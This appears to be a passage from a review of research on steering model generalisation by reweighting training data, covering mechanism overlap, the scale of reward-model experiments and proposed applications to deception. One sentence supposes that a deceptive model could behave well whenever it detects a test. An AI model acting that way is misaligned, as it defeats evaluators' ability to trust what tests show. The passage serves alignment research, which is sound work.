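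How well this works depends on how much the two mechanisms rely on the same examples. Suppose that each mechanism has one row in the susceptibility matrix, that both rows have length 1, and that c is their overlap. The smallest data change that shifts the unwanted mechanism by one unit and leaves the other fixed has length

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The length is 1 if the rows do not overlap, about 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9, and about 7.1 at 0.99. If the rows are identical, no reweighting can separate the mechanisms. A high overlap therefore requires a large change in the data, and the linear approximation is least reliable for large changes. Small errors in the measured rows also matter more when the overlap is high.

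The Hapax model lost most of its ability to copy but showed no clear loss on tasks such as translation, so copying and those tasks seem to depend on different training signals. In the reward model, adding observables protected the answers to harmless requests, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell further.

Researchers could check the overlap before retraining. For deception, they would measure one set of losses on tasks where a model has to detect a lie and another on tasks where it might tell one. If the two rows were nearly parallel, reweighting this data set would be unlikely to help, and the researchers would need new examples to separate the two abilities.

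### Scale and stated plans

All these proposals go far beyond the existing experiments. In the two patterning papers, the largest model whose susceptibilities the researchers measured has 9 billion parameters, and the largest they trained with the resulting data weights has 27 billion. Both were reward models, and the aim was to reduce style bias. Neither paper applies patterning to deception, power-seeking or a frontier model. Wang and Murfet say that more research is needed to apply the method to frontier models and to connect susceptibilities with safety.

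In the September paper, both of them list their affiliation as Resolution instead of Timaeus. The paper still aims at alignment but focuses more on practical results. Wang and colleagues call style bias a "litmus test", because people who cannot control such a trivial trait have little reason to expect to control more important ones. Controlling style is therefore a minimum requirement. By itself it is weak evidence about deception, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test, while a model that prefers long answers has no reason to hide it.

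Murfet is an author of both patterning papers, the position paper and the study with the mouse, so agreement among these four papers should not count as four independent judgements. A replication by researchers outside this group would be valuable.

Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle. The reward-model experiment reweighted a fixed set of answers, but an agent's actions help determine what data it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues identify this as a challenge for any attempt to control generalisation through data. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring how an agent's structure responds to changes in the reward or the starting situations, then using patterning to steer training, but they have not yet tried this.

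The grid with the cheese would be a good place to start. Researchers could use susceptibilities to choose which starting positions to make more common, without relying on the knowledge that the corner matters. They could then compare how long the networks stay in the corner stage with these changes, with random changes of the same size, and with the cheese simply moved more often.
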